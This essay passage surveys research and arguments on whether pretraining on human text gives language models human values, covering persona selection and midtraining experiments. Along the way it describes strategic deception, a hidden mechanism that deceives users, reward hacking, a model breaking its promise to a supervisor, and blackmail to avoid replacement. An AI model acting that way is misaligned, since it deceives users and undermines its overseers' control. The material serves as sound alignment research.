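Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between two invented characters, examines a later form of the comparison in which the part is a drunk. A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction, now a nickname for whatever might lie behind a chatbot's friendly manner. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues much as Yudkowsky does. He says that to predict the talk in a bar, you need to know everything the drinkers know as well as what you know yourself, and being drunk would only make that harder. In his view, predicting nice people doesn't make a system nice either.

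The optimist, Simplicia, asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply to arithmetic. Researchers have trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They looked inside and found that the networks had learned to predict the sums by calculating them, arranging the numbers in a circle and computing the answer from their positions. Doomimir replies that arithmetic is only knowledge, whereas drunkenness also affects the drinker.

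Values fall somewhere between the two. Much of kindness is noticing what other people need and working out how to help, and a network has to do something similar to predict a kind person's next sentence. But a kind person also acts on what she works out when nobody has asked her to play a part. The actress comparison concerns this tendency to act, and the clock-face networks don't show whether it comes with the ability to work out how to help.

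Simplicia argues that only behaviour matters for safety, since it makes no difference whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk as long as she stays in character. Doomimir expects trouble in situations that training never covered. He says a system may need a model of a nice person to work out what people will approve of, but there is no reason for that model to take control of the whole system, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't take over your brain.

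Simplicia gives the most important answer in the dialogue, which is that Doomimir's comparison assumes a reasoner that already has its own purposes and uses a model of people to serve them. An employee had aims before she met her boss, and an actress had a life before she got the part. "Language models aren't an agent that has a model," Simplicia says. "The model is the model." Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them only to improve predictions, so it isn't clear where a separate agent would come from or what it would want.

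Doomimir replies that this is true only for now. He thinks powerful systems will have to search for ways to reach a goal, and that such a search needs something like a slot for the goal. He also expects later training to push in that direction. People who rate a model's answers make mistakes, so a system that works out what raters like can score better than one that is simply nice. Simplicia points out that networks still learn to read handwritten digits when each correct label comes with twenty unreliable ones, but she acknowledges that this works only if the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. More ratings would not cancel out a mistake that all the raters share, such as favoring flattery.

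Simplicia also argues that if the network resembles an actress with goals of her own, that should lead to some testable prediction about how it behaves in new situations. Doomimir compares the system to a con man who repays a five-dollar loan so that you will lend him more. On his view, good behaviour while the stakes are low is no evidence of good intentions. Simplicia accepts that strategic deception could become a problem, but insists that any mismatch has to appear in behaviour under some conditions.

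On pretraining alone, Simplicia has the better argument. Doomimir says he isn't accusing GPT-4 of such deception, and most of his reasons concern search and reward, which come after pretraining. Simplicia would be wrong if researchers found the same aim in a base model whichever character it was writing. Doomimir would have to reconsider if systems that clearly search for ways to reach goals kept behaving well in unfamiliar situations where bad behaviour would give them an advantage. His con man comparison lets him discount much of this evidence, which is a weakness in his position.

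Tests of whether models can recognise their own writing provide some evidence on whether a base model contains a self. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can tell when they are generating the text in front of them, while base models cannot. According to the paper, these post-trained models are really recognising the Assistant's writing. This fits Simplicia's view, since post-training seems to produce the nearest thing to a self. But an agent could have aims without being able to recognise its own writing.

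### Having a concept of goodness and acting on it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer readers' objections on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One page, *If AIs are trained on human data*, argues that training on human text makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but that this doesn't help much. A network learns concepts of love, friendship and kindness from human text because it needs them to predict words, and some of its drives may end up loosely connected to those concepts. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that caring about people in the right way is a very narrow target. They compare training on human text to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with spelling mistakes allowed, instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys will still fail, even though the task is vastly easier.

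Gradient descent corrects the network at every step against text by people who mostly care about others, and it has already hit the narrow target of fluent English, so training is less random than the comparison to a typing monkey assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that training corrects only the network's words. They write in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* that an AI that imitates a drunk doesn't become drunk. They add that people respond to kindness and moral lessons as they do because of how human brains work, so an AI could respond differently.

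Their better argument, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. The piece discusses emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. They count this result as a small piece of good news, because if bad traits come together, good ones may too. But they point out that ChatGPT will say nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and yet it has encouraged them. They think what matters is the machinery that chooses which persona the model presents.

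In the first section's terms, ChatGPT can voice the view but has not internalised it. This is good evidence about ChatGPT but weaker evidence about pretraining, because ChatGPT had also gone through post-training, which partly rewards answers that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. A base model with the same gap between professed and practised values would support Yudkowsky and Soares more directly, but a base model has no usual persona that could be inconsistent.

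Good conduct in today's chatbots would not refute them, since their main claim is about AI far more capable than people. The strongest evidence against them would be a series of increasingly capable systems that kept acting on their stated values in situations further and further from training. Failures like ChatGPT's would also have to become rarer.

### How observed text becomes behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI that would learn as brains do, bases an argument on the difference between predicting speech and producing it. Someone who hears a friend say "pass the salt" may predict the sound of the last word, but to say it herself she has to send commands to her mouth and larynx, and no simple rule turns the prediction into those commands. Byrnes says people copy others only because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it.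 For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

During pretraining, when the next letter in the text is "a", gradient descent makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". The network therefore copies people without first admiring them or wanting anything from them.

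His argument undermines the analogy with fieldworkers but makes its conclusion more plausible. Pretraining has no counterpart to Evans-Pritchard's loneliness or the welcome that the Apostles gave Jules-Rosette, so their reports are little help in understanding it. The people who resisted are no better guide. Kathleen Blee could read racist publications for a year without writing like them because reading didn't train her to write, whereas a network trained on the same publications would produce more text like them.

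Byrnes thinks that when a network learns to reproduce human behaviour, human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie that behaviour. He uses this to explain why chatbots have mostly seemed nice. People who are kind in internet text usually don't betray others as soon as circumstances change, so a network that copies them learns kindness that lasts.

He is far more pessimistic about AI that learns by pursuing rewards. Suppose such a system sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it has no wish to queue unless it already wants some. The same goes for what it learns about Ahmed's feelings. In this case Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that understanding people doesn't make anyone care about them. He disagrees about present language models, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he explicitly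 rejects the argument of Yudkowsky's essay on predictors. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Byrnes's argument has some weak points. The London volunteers whose patience moved toward a computer's had no obvious reason to want to be like it. Garvert and colleagues' explanation is that people use the same circuitry to value things for themselves and for others. If that is right, observation could change people more directly than Byrnes allows. He could reply that the volunteers unconsciously wanted to be like the computer, but then it would be hard to say what evidence would refute him.

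Byrnes also estimates that imitation accounts for 99% of the competent behaviour of current models. He illustrates this with numbers for a difficult proof, which he admits are invented. A random network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and post-training raises it to 30%. Pretraining supplies 47 of the total gain of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. But post-training supplies nearly all of the gain in how often the model succeeds, and this second measure matters more for knowing what a model usually does.

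Misers and philanthropists share the desires that a network picks up from predicting people, so those desires don't determine the network's default. Byrnes's account of why models are nice would be wrong if they regularly turned cruel in situations where the people they learned from would have stayed kind. He acknowledges that models don't always generalise as people would, and mentions the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot once made.

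### The persona selection model

If pretraining supplies many sets of desires, something has to select among them. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training does most of this selection. Earlier writers had described a language model as a simulator whose characters come and go with the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in such a system, explains that the newer theory revises this view by giving one character, the Assistant, a privileged status after post-training. The model can still produce the other characters, but it returns to the Assistant.

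With the context left out, the first section's mixture formula becomes:

p(text) = the sum, over personas, of p(persona) × p(text | persona)

Marks and colleagues add a rule for what training does to it. Given an example in which the Assistant replies to a request, ask what sort of character would have replied that way. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. If training worked exactly like learning from evidence, the change would follow Bayes' rule:

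p(persona | text) = p(persona) × p(text | persona) / p(text)

Suppose the model starts with only two hypotheses about the Assistant. It gives a probability of 0.2 to a careless programmer, who writes bad code 90% of the time, and 0.8 to a careful one, who does so 10% of the time. Then it trains on one example in which the Assistant writes bad code. The careless programmer contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the probability of this example, and the careful one contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of the careless programmer therefore rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. A second such example raises it to about 0.95.

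| Bad examples so far | Probability that the Assistant is careless | Chance that its next code is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by arguing that a careless programmer is probably careless about other things, such as checking facts or keeping promises. Training on careless code would therefore change how the Assistant behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

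The rule also implies that bad examples should do little harm when the user asks for them. A careful programmer asked for insecure code would supply it as readily as a careless one. If each would do so with probability 0.9, the probability of the careless persona stays at 0.2 however many examples follow. Marks and colleagues report that models trained with such requests do not become broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

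Other evidence suggests that what a model has read about a character affects how it plays that character. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any replies in German. When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. The analogy with fieldworkers depends on a similar step, from knowing how someone behaves to behaving that way. But the model took this step only after the researchers told it to be Pangolin.

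The Assistant also has habits that its developers had no obvious reason to train. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a familiar example from writing about dangerous AI. These habits seem to be left over from training on text about people and fictional machines.

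Measurements of the network's internal activity also support the theory. In one study, the pattern that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The network evidently represents the Assistant using features it first learned for representing people. However, Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to find than features learned from scratch, which would bias the evidence toward their theory.

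### What would refute it?

With suitable assumptions, the persona selection model can explain opposite results. Suppose a language model starts with probabilities of 0.01 for a malicious programmer, 0.19 for a careless one and 0.8 for a careful one, and that the malicious programmer writes bad code 95% of the time. After two bad examples, the language model should assign a probability of only about 0.05 to the malicious persona, because careless programmers are far more common. But if the flaw looks so deliberate that a careless programmer would produce it 10% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time, the same two examples raise that probability to 0.82. Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model, so a supporter of the theory could have explained either outcome afterwards. Predictions made before an experiment would be much better evidence.

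Some mistakes that no ordinary person would make also seem to count against the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said this was incorrect and, a line later, that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water would have a scientist character give the wrong figure. This explanation is reasonable, but it could be applied to almost any strange behaviour. It would fail, however, if a chatbot competently pursued an aim that no human or fictional character would have, across many situations.

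### Is there an agent outside the persona?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything a chatbot does. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a shoggoth that has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network runs the characters as an operating system runs programs, and only the characters have aims.

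A third possibility, between these extremes, is that post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone asks about the Games. Bob would honestly say he doesn't know, so the chatbot would deceive the user without any of its characters lying.

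The Olympics example applies to values as well as honesty. Each persona could have absorbed decent human values from pretraining, while the mechanism that selects among them served some other end, such as keeping users talking. Asking any one persona about its values would not reveal this. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about the mechanism that selects the persona.

The mixture formula can't settle the matter, because a shoggoth that played its parts perfectly would fit it as well as an operating system would. *R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to adopt useful personas, uses a similar split between selecting a persona and carrying it out, and notes that the split describes the model's behaviour and doesn't require two separate modules inside the network.

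Tests outside ordinary conversation provide some evidence. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated "Please write me a poem about cats" as part of a programming file and continued the file. A shoggoth with steady aims might pursue them there too, but none appeared. But in the coin-flip test from the first section, Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences affected words it was writing for the user. The model also always changed the subject when it was given, outside any chat, the first lines of instructions for making anthrax.

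Marks and colleagues give three explanations for these exceptions. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to tell stories in which things go as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. The first explanation would mean there is agency outside the persona, though an agent with the Assistant's preferences is much less alarming than a shoggoth with alien ones.

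*ANIMASK* (2026) measured something similar in fiction by having six models play characters from 40 books and scripts. At 3,846 points where a character had to make a decision, it compared the character's choice with what the model did without the persona. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default was something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. The replayed stories were also flatter and cooler than the originals and left more tensions unresolved.

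So something in these models persists when the character changes. It could be caution carried over from the Assistant, and caution alone hardly amounts to a plan. To show that there is an agent outside the persona, researchers would have to find different characters making choices that served the same goal, even though none of them had that goal. To rule out such an agent, they would need an account of the Assistant that correctly predicted the chatbot's behavior, even in situations designed to bring out hidden aims. A few years of such tests without surprises would make an agent of this kind unlikely.

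### Knowledge that comes with values

Francis Heylighen claims in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a model's output doesn't separate knowledge from values. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences among options. Most are implicit, so people use them without being able to list them. For example, someone buying a coat considers its price, warmth, looks and durability, and ignores many other facts about it.

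Heylighen argues that intelligence needs such preferences. There are too many facts and possible actions for any computer to consider them all, which is known as the frame problem. He thinks a language model copes because it has absorbed a sense of what is relevant from human text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, doesn't apply to these models.

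But he also denies that language models have goals of their own. He thinks drives come from living things' need to keep themselves alive, whereas a language model produces text for others and gets its goals from their requests. On his account, a model absorbs human values without wanting anything for itself, and the remaining task is to make sure it applies its ethical values intelligently.

The argument about relevance is persuasive but limited, because a good fraudster also knows what is relevant. He notices that a widow lives alone and has recently sold her house, and a model that writes his letters convincingly has to pick out the same facts. The values that guide attention can therefore serve someone who does not care about the widow.

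A model that kept its full competence while steadily pursuing an aim foreign to human text would be evidence against Heylighen's view. A model that resisted being switched off for its own sake would also be evidence against it, although the model might only be imitating a machine from science fiction.

### Whether personas survive reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to make models better at tasks such as programming and mathematics. It can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to copy, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. Marks and colleagues accept that large amounts of it could give a language model aims that belong to no persona.

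Marks and colleagues have two reasons to think this hasn't happened yet. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has, although studies disagree about how much. Second, a network that can already play people who pursue goals can easily earn rewards by adapting one of them. They compare this to evolution, which made wings and flippers out of existing forelimbs. Developers expanded post-training greatly during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became a worse guide to chatbot behavior. They call this an intuitive impression, and it comes from people who already found the theory useful.

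Byrnes expects the human part of a model's behaviour to shrink. He divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and everything else. He argues that rewarding nice answers increases both kinds of kindness equally, since they look the same to a rater, and that rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks by any available means then favours the treacherous kind. He cites users' reports that models trained in this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones, but acknowledges that some early training tasks had faults that let cheating succeed. If developers fixed the tasks and the cheating stopped, even as the amount of reinforcement learning kept growing, his prediction would look wrong.

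In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but still expects personas to fail to make superintelligence safe. A persona can influence which options a reasoning model thinks of and which one it picks. Suppose a robot running Claude wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly Claude won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea, because human text is full of people who know not to kick babies. But that text contains no examples of a kind superintelligence facing choices that no human has understood, so the model would have to extrapolate. Bostock doubts that a persona trained extensively on programming and mathematics problems would extend its values as a thoughtful person would.

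One commenter replied that there need not be a sudden break, because the motives that training had strengthened would mostly persist as the model became more capable. The commenter added that a persona that turned bad on gaining power would have been bad underneath all along. Another pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. These replies weaken the contrast with humans, but they don't show that the motives would persist.

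Some researchers hope to use personas for safety, but one of their papers, *a case for model persona research*, concedes that enough optimisation might always produce certain tendencies, whichever persona a developer started with. Developers could test this by giving several copies of one base model different personas, then putting each copy through the same long course of reinforcement learning. If the copies ended up with the same aims, rather than still differing as their original personas did, the rewards would have overridden whatever the personas had taken from human text.

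## Experiments that change what a model reads before it becomes an assistant

Researchers can test how text affects a model by training several models in the same way, except for part of the text, and comparing how they behave. This is close to raising the same person twice, once among the villagers and once somewhere else, which nobody can do. Training from scratch is expensive, so many researchers instead train copies of one base model on different documents during midtraining.

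### Stories about good and bad AIs

The web is full of writing about dangerous AI, from film plots to technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models misbehave. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in midtraining. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, a word filter removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, roughly 9% of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which were about 1% of their training data. In one model's documents, AIs did the wrong thing when the stakes were high, and in the other's they did the right thing.

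Existing language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each described an AI facing a choice, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. In every question, the bad option would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by keeping it running or getting it more resources. Some questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety and others from a textbook. The invented documents covered only the scenarios from the articles, so the textbook questions test whether their effect spreads to new situations.

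| What the base model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model came slightly closer to guessing. There was also no rise on the textbook questions. Guessing can't explain the fall to 9% and 6%, so the experiment gives good evidence that reading about good AIs improves a base model's choices on these questions. It gives much weaker evidence that reading about bad AIs makes them worse.

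The model trained on very little text about AI is the most relevant to the analogy with fieldworkers, because it had to answer mainly from what it had learned about people. It chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Perhaps training on human writing in general produces fairly decent behavior by default, and writing about AI makes it worse. But this model's training text also included almost nothing about the kind of situation in the questions, so it may have failed to identify what an AI could gain from the bad option.

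All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Most of the safety examples were about refusing harmful requests, and few concerned deception or seeking power. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good AIs. The model that had read about bad AIs also chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply become like the AIs they read about.

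Training on the good documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. It also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment when they were later trained on bad examples.

### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment that used some of these documents to train a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, a commercial model that reasons at length before answering. Korbak and colleagues trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs and another on the same number about bad ones, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without any safety training.

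The three copies ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, but the gaps between them were smaller. All three chose well far more often than the 6.9-billion-weight models had.

The pattern did not hold in conversations. On most of the seven chat tests, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about as well as the copy that had read about good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. The two exceptions were a scenario where the model could blackmail a person to avoid being replaced, in which reading about good AIs helped more, and a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, in which reading about bad AIs helped more.

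The researchers also gave the three copies longer tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. The copies' average results across these tests did not differ significantly.

If the model had taken on the character of the AIs it read about, it should have behaved worse after thousands of stories about bad ones. Korbak and colleagues suggest that both sets of documents made this kind of failure more salient to the model, so that later training could teach good behaviour more efficiently. They also mention that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would be less welcome. In either case, the models would have gained something closer to knowledge than to values.

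The effect probably didn't fade just because 340 million tokens of documents, added late, were too few. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens through the whole of training, but when they instead added only 500 million near the end, their base models' answers changed even more. A description of an AI behaving well may affect how a model answers a question about such a situation more easily than it affects what the model does fifty steps into a programming task.

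### Reading about oneself

Suppose the anthropologist reads thousands of reports about how visiting anthropologists behave in the village before she goes there. When she arrives, her hosts tell her she is the visiting anthropologist. The reports would probably affect her conduct, since she would have learned from them what someone in her position does. Her conduct would show very little about whether she had come to share the villagers' values.

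The documents about AIs work similarly, because the test begins by telling the model that it is an AI assistant. If the persona selection model is right, these documents change what sort of character the network predicts an AI assistant will be, without necessarily changing how the network would act as any other character. Tice and colleagues define what they measure as the behaviour a base model draws on when it takes on a particular persona.

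An experiment about animals also had the model read about what AIs like itself are like. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a few thousand documents in which organisations that considered animals' welfare got better results. The documents never told the reader to care about animals, but the template behind them claimed that an AI taught to be helpful, honest and harmless comes to feel compassion for other creatures on its own.

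Brazilek and Tidmarsh then asked the model 26 questions about situations involving animals, and another model graded the reasoning in its answers. The model trained on documents scored 77%, while a model trained on questions about animals with compassionate answers scored 40%. The documents also made the model more compassionate toward people, whom they had not covered, so it learned more than a few phrases about animals. However, the model trained on documents was trained on about 27 times as many tokens on the subject, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a better way to teach a value.

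Brazilek and Tidmarsh also describe an earlier result about reward hacking, which means using a trick to score well on a task instead of doing what the task was for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that training models on documents stating that language models reward hack made them do it more, and that documents stating the opposite made them do it less. This is a fairly clear case of descriptions alone changing behaviour, and the descriptions were again about the kind of system being trained.

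Documents can change a model's behaviour without changing its values. In one experiment, OpenAI researchers wrote documents about what an AI gets rewarded for when a rule prevents it from finishing a task. Some described a grader, the program that scores the AI's work, that rewards finishing at any cost, and company leaders who want honesty. Others described the reverse. The researchers then gave the model a programming task that it could complete only with a forbidden tool, which it had promised a supervisor not to use. After long reinforcement learning, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Similarly, an employee who learns that his boss never checks receipts may start to pad his expenses without changing his opinion of the practice.

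*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that reading can give a model a value. A model spec is a document in which developers set out how their model should behave. In a deliberately silly example, the researchers trained two copies of a base model, each on documents discussing a different spec. Both specs had the model prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie, but one explained this by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

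Afterwards, the copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy agreed with more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents must have determined what the copies learned from the conversations, which mentioned neither value. Copies that had read a spec but had no training on the cheeses showed the same tendencies more weakly. This reverses the order in interpretive drift, where magicians began with the practice and picked up the explanations later. A small amount of practice turned an explanation the model had already read into a preference that it applied to new cases. But these documents, too, were about how the model itself should behave.

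Aydin and colleagues propose putting nearly all pretraining text in a first-person frame, so that the model seems to be reading about itself. For example, a model would read a first-person account that begins "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" instead of the bare text of the novel. They expect the single "I" to tie knowledge and values together more tightly than ordinary pretraining does, but they haven't tested this. The proposal assumes that reading about other people without such a frame leaves a model less committed to any values. Checking this would require varying what the model reads about people.

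### Models that have read only old books

The simplest way to change what a model reads is to train it only on text from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of these texts and may offend people. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on present-day web text. Comparing the two models' moral judgements would be a good test of how pretraining affects values, but Levine and colleagues compared them on language, arithmetic, general knowledge and programming.

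*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers had talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern chatbot, complete unfinished sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. One was about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both. Then 240 people in Britain and the United States each talked to one of the models and tried to predict its verdicts. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

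People evidently found talkie's outlook worse than they had expected the past's to be. But this measures modern readers' reactions, and the two models differ in size and style as well as in the age of the text they were trained on. Yakura and colleagues also caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed.

Another difficulty is that talkie had been through post-training. Levine and colleagues first trained it to converse, using examples drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. If the chatbot's replies express disapproval of a wife taking a job, that could have come from the books and newspapers in its pretraining data or from an 1859 etiquette manual. They then had modern Claude models rate its replies and talk with it, which they admit made its behaviour less true to the period. After this stage, an earlier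 version of talkie replied in bulleted lists.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influences out of post-training as well. Their model has 7.24 billion weights and read only text published up to 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, they accepted a response only if all its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from a particular old document. They measured how surprising events after 1913 were to the model but did not test its values. Still, their method would make it easier to attribute an old-fashioned opinion to old text.

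A base model avoids the problem because nobody has yet given it a character. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes three small models trained on Polish print from before 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines. Much of what was printed then was antisemitic. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million weights wrote about the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure in the antisemitic press. The largest model, with 349 million weights, wrote a serious-sounding column full of invented population figures.

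The more informative test used 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). The researcher read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1% of all continuations were prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

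The model could write an antisemitic column when the prompt called for one, but it seldom produced prejudiced text when the prompt was about something else. We would expect this of a base model that by default imitates a mixture of the authors its context suggests. An assistant made from this model might still be prejudiced when a user asked about Jews, because most of the model's training text on that subject was hostile.

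Later training may not easily replace what a model learned from the old or modern text it was first trained on. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that a modern model given examples of period prose still did not write in period style. Training it further on such prose produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on historical text. Their evidence is about style, which is easier to measure than outlook, and further training might change a model's opinions more easily than its style.

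### Adding and removing toxic text

Other researchers have kept the period fixed and changed how much abuse a model reads. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on carefully cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25% of each model's training text, and the amount of clean text was the same for every model.

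They then had each model continue passages from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minorities, and scored the continuations for toxicity with an automatic tool. They repeated the test after applying several methods to make the models more polite. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another was steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. They also tried two standard kinds of post-training, one on example responses and one on preferences between responses.

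| Treatment of the model | Toxicity score, clean text only | Toxicity score, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The first row supports the idea that a model's default moves toward the people whose text it predicts. These people were not AIs, and nobody told the model that it was one of them. But after every treatment in the table, the model that had read 4chan was less toxic than the other model.

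Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so it mixes rare ones up with others. If it was trained on little abusive text, suppressing its representation of abuse also disturbs unrelated abilities. With more examples, the representation becomes more distinct, and later training can suppress it with less effect on other abilities. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity detected toxic text slightly more accurately in the model whose training text included 4chan. But steered models became more toxic again once 4chan made up more than about a tenth of the training text.

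*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of removing toxic text. When the researchers cut about 9% of one large collection, their measures of toxic writing fell by an average of 18%, while the model's ability to recognise toxicity fell by about 1%. Training on abusive text therefore affects both how well a model recognises abuse and how readily it writes it, sometimes by very different amounts.

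Kathleen Blee already opposed racism when she read racist publications, whereas the 4chan model's opposition to abuse came from a prompt, steering or later training. Prompts designed to extract harmful answers succeeded about 80% of the time on both untreated models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained on clean text and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model.

This pattern also helps explain the odd results with documents about bad AIs. In experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI, models that had read about misbehaviour sometimes did better after post-training than models that had not. The documents had pushed the base model's default towards misbehaviour, but someone who tested only the finished assistants could easily conclude that the documents had done no harm, or had even made the model good.

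### Small models, simple tests and later training

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and a larger network might keep what it knows about bad behaviour more separate from how it behaves. Tice and colleagues answer that the influence of pretraining seems to grow with size. They cite Ji and others, who found that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining after further training, and that this tendency was stronger in larger models trained on more data. The effect faded in OpenAI's larger model, but that model also had far more reinforcement learning than any of the small ones, so its size may not be the reason.

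A more serious problem is that choosing between two written options is a poor measure of disposition. A base model that picks the honest option may only be predicting what an AI assistant would say, which any good predictor can do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simple, and point out that their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. This defends their choice of method, but a model's answer about a situation still isn't evidence of how it would act in that situation.

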